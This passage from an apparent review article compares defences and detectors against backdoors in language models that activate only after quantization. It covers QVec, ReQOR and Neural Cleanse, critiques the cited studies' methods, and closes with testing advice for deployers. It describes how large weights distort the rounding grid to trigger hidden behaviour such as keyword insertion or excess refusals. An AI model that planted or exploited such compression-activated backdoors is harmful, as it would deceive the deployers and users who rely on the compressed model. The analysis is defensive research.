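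Their language-model test is more informative, because the attacked model remained usable. They trained Gemma-2B to insert a keyword and encouraged each row of its MLP matrices to contain one weight near 10. The 8-bit model used the keyword in 89.7% of its responses. QVec lowered this to 0.33%, and the MMLU score fell only from 36.7 to 36.1. The closest case in Seo and colleagues' table is keyword insertion on Qwen2.5-3B in INT8, where QVec lowered the ASR only from 96.00% to 94.67%.

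The outcomes probably differ mainly because the large weights play different roles. Yang and colleagues added them to attacks that already worked without them, hoping to make the rounding errors harder to correct. Those attacks still depended on how ordinary weights round, so QVec could disturb them. In Zhan and colleagues' attack, the large weights distort the grid, and the distortion itself activates the behaviour.

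Yang and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack they tested it on, while Seo and colleagues used attack code from an independent group. QVec normally uses the attack success rate to search for α, but Seo and colleagues kept α at 0.3. A search might have improved QVec's results, although the distorted grid would still have affected them at any α below 1.

There is also some doubt about how far Yang and colleagues distorted the grid. They say that a largest weight of 10 gives a rounding step of 10/7, or about 1.43, in 8-bit quantization. But a symmetric 8-bit grid has 127 steps on each side of zero, so the step would be 10/127, or about 0.08. A step of 10/7 fits a 4-bit grid, and QVec left the most of the backdoor in the 4-bit CIFAR-10 test. Yang and colleagues conclude that QVec is robust to a "reasonably strong adaptive attacker". That holds for the attacker they built, but Seo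 and colleagues' results show that it does not extend to every attack that uses large weights.

### Backdoor detectors on compressed models

Existing backdoor detectors, which aim to catch a bad model rather than repair it, can fail on compressed models. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five established defences on compressed image classifiers. None flagged the INT8 models, in which the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

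The experiment is narrower than this result suggests. Pandey and Ye tested one network, ResNet-18, on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign collection GTSRB. They planted one ordinary backdoor, triggered by a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, which was already active at full precision. Only one of the five defences, Neural Cleanse, detected it at full precision, once on each dataset, so quantization reduced detections from two out of ten to none. Pandey and Ye kept the standard settings from the defences' original papers and acknowledge that more tuning might have helped.

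Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign every image to a given class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the pattern for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. In the INT8 model, the pattern for every class had a size of exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye think quantization flattened the surface the method searches, so the search reached the same poor solution for every class.

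A simpler explanation may be that the software left most of the network uncompressed. The experiment used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts a network's linear layers but not its convolutions, and a ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolutions. This would explain why clean accuracy and attack success were identical to one decimal place before and after compression. The ten pattern sizes may also be identical because the software could not pass gradients back through the converted layer, so the search never started.

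If so, a deployer could avoid the problem by storing the rounded weights as ordinary decimal numbers, which keeps their values but allows gradients to be computed. Pandey and Ye simulated 4-bit quantization in this way, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

The advice to run detectors before quantization is sound for ordinary backdoors, but a detector has nothing to find at that stage if the backdoor is compression-activated. A deployer who doesn't know which kind to expect has to scan the model both before and after quantization.

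### Compression methods not yet tested

Seo and colleagues tested only INT8, NF4 and FP4, the formats that the three main attacks target. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues report defence results for GPTQ, AWQ, GGUF or pruning, although people use all four to shrink language models. The results above may not carry over to these methods.

GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the rounding errors so far. A weight can therefore end up more than half a rounding step from its original value, in which case the arithmetic behind QVec no longer holds. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for typical inputs before rounding them. GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, supports many quantization schemes, so a result for one might not hold for another.

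Pruning sets some weights to zero instead of rounding them. Pandey and Ye cite earlier work on backdoors that pruning activates. QVec's formula can also be applied to pruning. If the pruner removes a weight w, its entry in δ is −w, so subtracting αδ changes the weight to (1 + α)w. Suppose the pruner removes every weight smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, and α is 0.3. A weight of 0.08 becomes 0.104 and is kept in the second pruning, while a weight of 0.07 becomes 0.091 and is still removed. QVec would therefore keep the largest of the pruned weights, but only an experiment could show whether that stops an attack.

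ReQOR needs only the original and compressed versions of each linear layer, so a defender could apply it to any of these methods without changing the formula. How well it works would depend on whether harmless prompts reveal the errors that the attack uses, which may differ between compression methods.

### What a deployer can do now

The most useful precaution is to test the compressed model itself, in every format the deployer plans to use and with the software that will run it. The same attack can succeed in one format and fail in another.

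The full-precision model is still useful for comparison. A deployer can give both versions the same prompts and look for differences in how often they refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, write insecure code or mention particular names. The deployer doesn't need to know the attack, but can find only the kinds of change they measure. The comparison will also miss a backdoor that needs a trigger, unless the prompts contain that trigger.

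Such tests need enough prompts to distinguish a real change from chance. Q-Misalign made one INT8 version of Qwen2.5-3B refuse 5.33% of harmless requests, compared with 0.67% at full precision. In a test with 150 prompts, that is eight refusals against one, which is only weak evidence of a change. With 1,500 prompts, the same rates would give 80 against 10, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a behaviour never appears in n independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate for prompts of that kind is about 3/n. That limit is 2% for 150 prompts and 0.2% for 1,500.

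After applying a defence, the deployer should measure both the unwanted behaviour and utility again. The models that collapsed under QVec would pass if only attack success were measured, and the Qwen model that refused most requests after L²QER would pass if only MMLU were measured. Of the defences compared, rank-32 ReQOR has the best record for a deployer who cannot rule out large weights, because it was the only low-memory option that worked against both kinds of attack. However, it has not been tested against a backdoor designed to evade it.

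The most dependable defence is to run the model at the precision in which the publisher released it, which avoids the rounding that these attacks need but takes more memory. For Seo and colleagues' models, 16-bit weights would take about 1.7 times as much memory as the quantized versions. Moving from 4 bits to 8 is not enough, since the attacks often worked just as well in INT8. Higher precision also doesn't stop ordinary backdoors or harmful behaviour that the attacker failed to hide. One of the Qwen2.5-3B models that ACL attacked complied with 23.33% of harmful requests before compression.
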